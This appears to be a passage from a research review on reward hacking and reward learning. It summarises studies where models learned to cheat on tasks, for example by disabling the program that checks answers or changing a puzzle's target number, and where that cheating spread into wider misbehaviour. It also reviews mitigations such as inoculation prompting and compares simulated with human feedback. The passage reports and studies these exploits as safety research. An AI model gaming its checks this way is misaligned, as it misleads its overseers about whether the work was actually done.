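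Safety training based on human preferences only partly corrected this. After safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted through tools over many steps. Safety training on more varied tasks worked better. Preventing the cheating also kept the wider misbehaviour from developing. Developers can try to prevent cheating with a penalty, but penalising what a detector flags can leave misbehaviour that it does not flag.

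Another change, *inoculation prompting*, left the reward as it was and told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these particular tasks. The model still cheated on nearly all of them, but other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The method therefore limits what else the model learns from cheating, but the reward still has to be fixed if the model must do the task properly.

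*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a follow-up that supports this result and shows that the choice of method matters. Models again misbehaved more after learning to hack their reward, but inoculation prompts kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to do so. The researchers also tried to teach a model the same idea beforehand by training it on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief far more often, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor test of whether this kind of training will carry over.

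How a model learns to cheat can also affect which exploit it uses. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the program that checked the answers. They first trained some models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% passed the check by cheating. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples cheated on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by disabling the check. A 3-billion-parameter model without such examples cheated on 61%, always by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A correction trained only on the 7-billion-parameter model's exploits would have had no examples of a changed target. The cheating also carried over to other programming tests, such as HumanEval.

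### How far simulated feedback can stand in for people

Most of the evidence on new agents and longer optimisation comes from tests in which programs or gold models replaced people. This evidence includes the experiments by McKinney and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, the tests of ITERS and PBRR, and the Pong failure. Bukharin and colleagues used human preferences in one of their two settings, but language models and another reward model judged the resulting policies. Beigi and colleagues trained their reward model for sycophancy on human preferences but measured the results automatically. In the Anthropic study, human preferences shaped the safety training, while the coding rewards were automatic.

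Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with automatic ones. On most of their seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 5,500 automatic labels or slightly worse, and often matched about 3,300 automatic ones. In simulated robotics, a human label was usually worth between half and one automatic label. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so these ratios are rough.

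Agents sometimes learned more from human feedback than from the game's own score, as in a driving game where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, however, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from human error, disagreement between labellers, or the uneven pace at which people worked. An uneven pace could concentrate the labels on a few stages of the agent's learning, which experiments with automatic labels normally avoid. Similar gaps in the labels seem to have caused the failures with new agents in HalfCheetah, so rewards learned from real people may be more fragile than the simulated tests suggest.

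| Test | Main evidence | Feedback | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances of a marked fault | Beigi and colleagues greatly reduced three known exploits; a length correction retested by Lamparth and colleagues overshot | Human preferences in part, with automatic measurement | Moderate: corrections often carry over, but not reliably to new kinds of prompt |
| A new agent | McKinney and colleagues found failures with frozen rewards; the repaired rewards of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly worked | Simulated | Good evidence that failures occur, weak evidence on how often |
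| Longer or stronger optimisation | Wolf and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues delayed or reduced overoptimisation by updating the reward model | Mostly simulated, with human preferences in one setting | Fairly strong that updates help; no evidence that they remove the limit |
| An exploit nobody has marked | The Auditors of Beigi and colleagues protected mainly against related exploits; chat-based safety training at Anthropic did not carry over to tasks with tools | Human preferences in part, with automatic rewards and measurement | Moderate that narrow corrections can fail; weak that any correction covers unrelated exploits |
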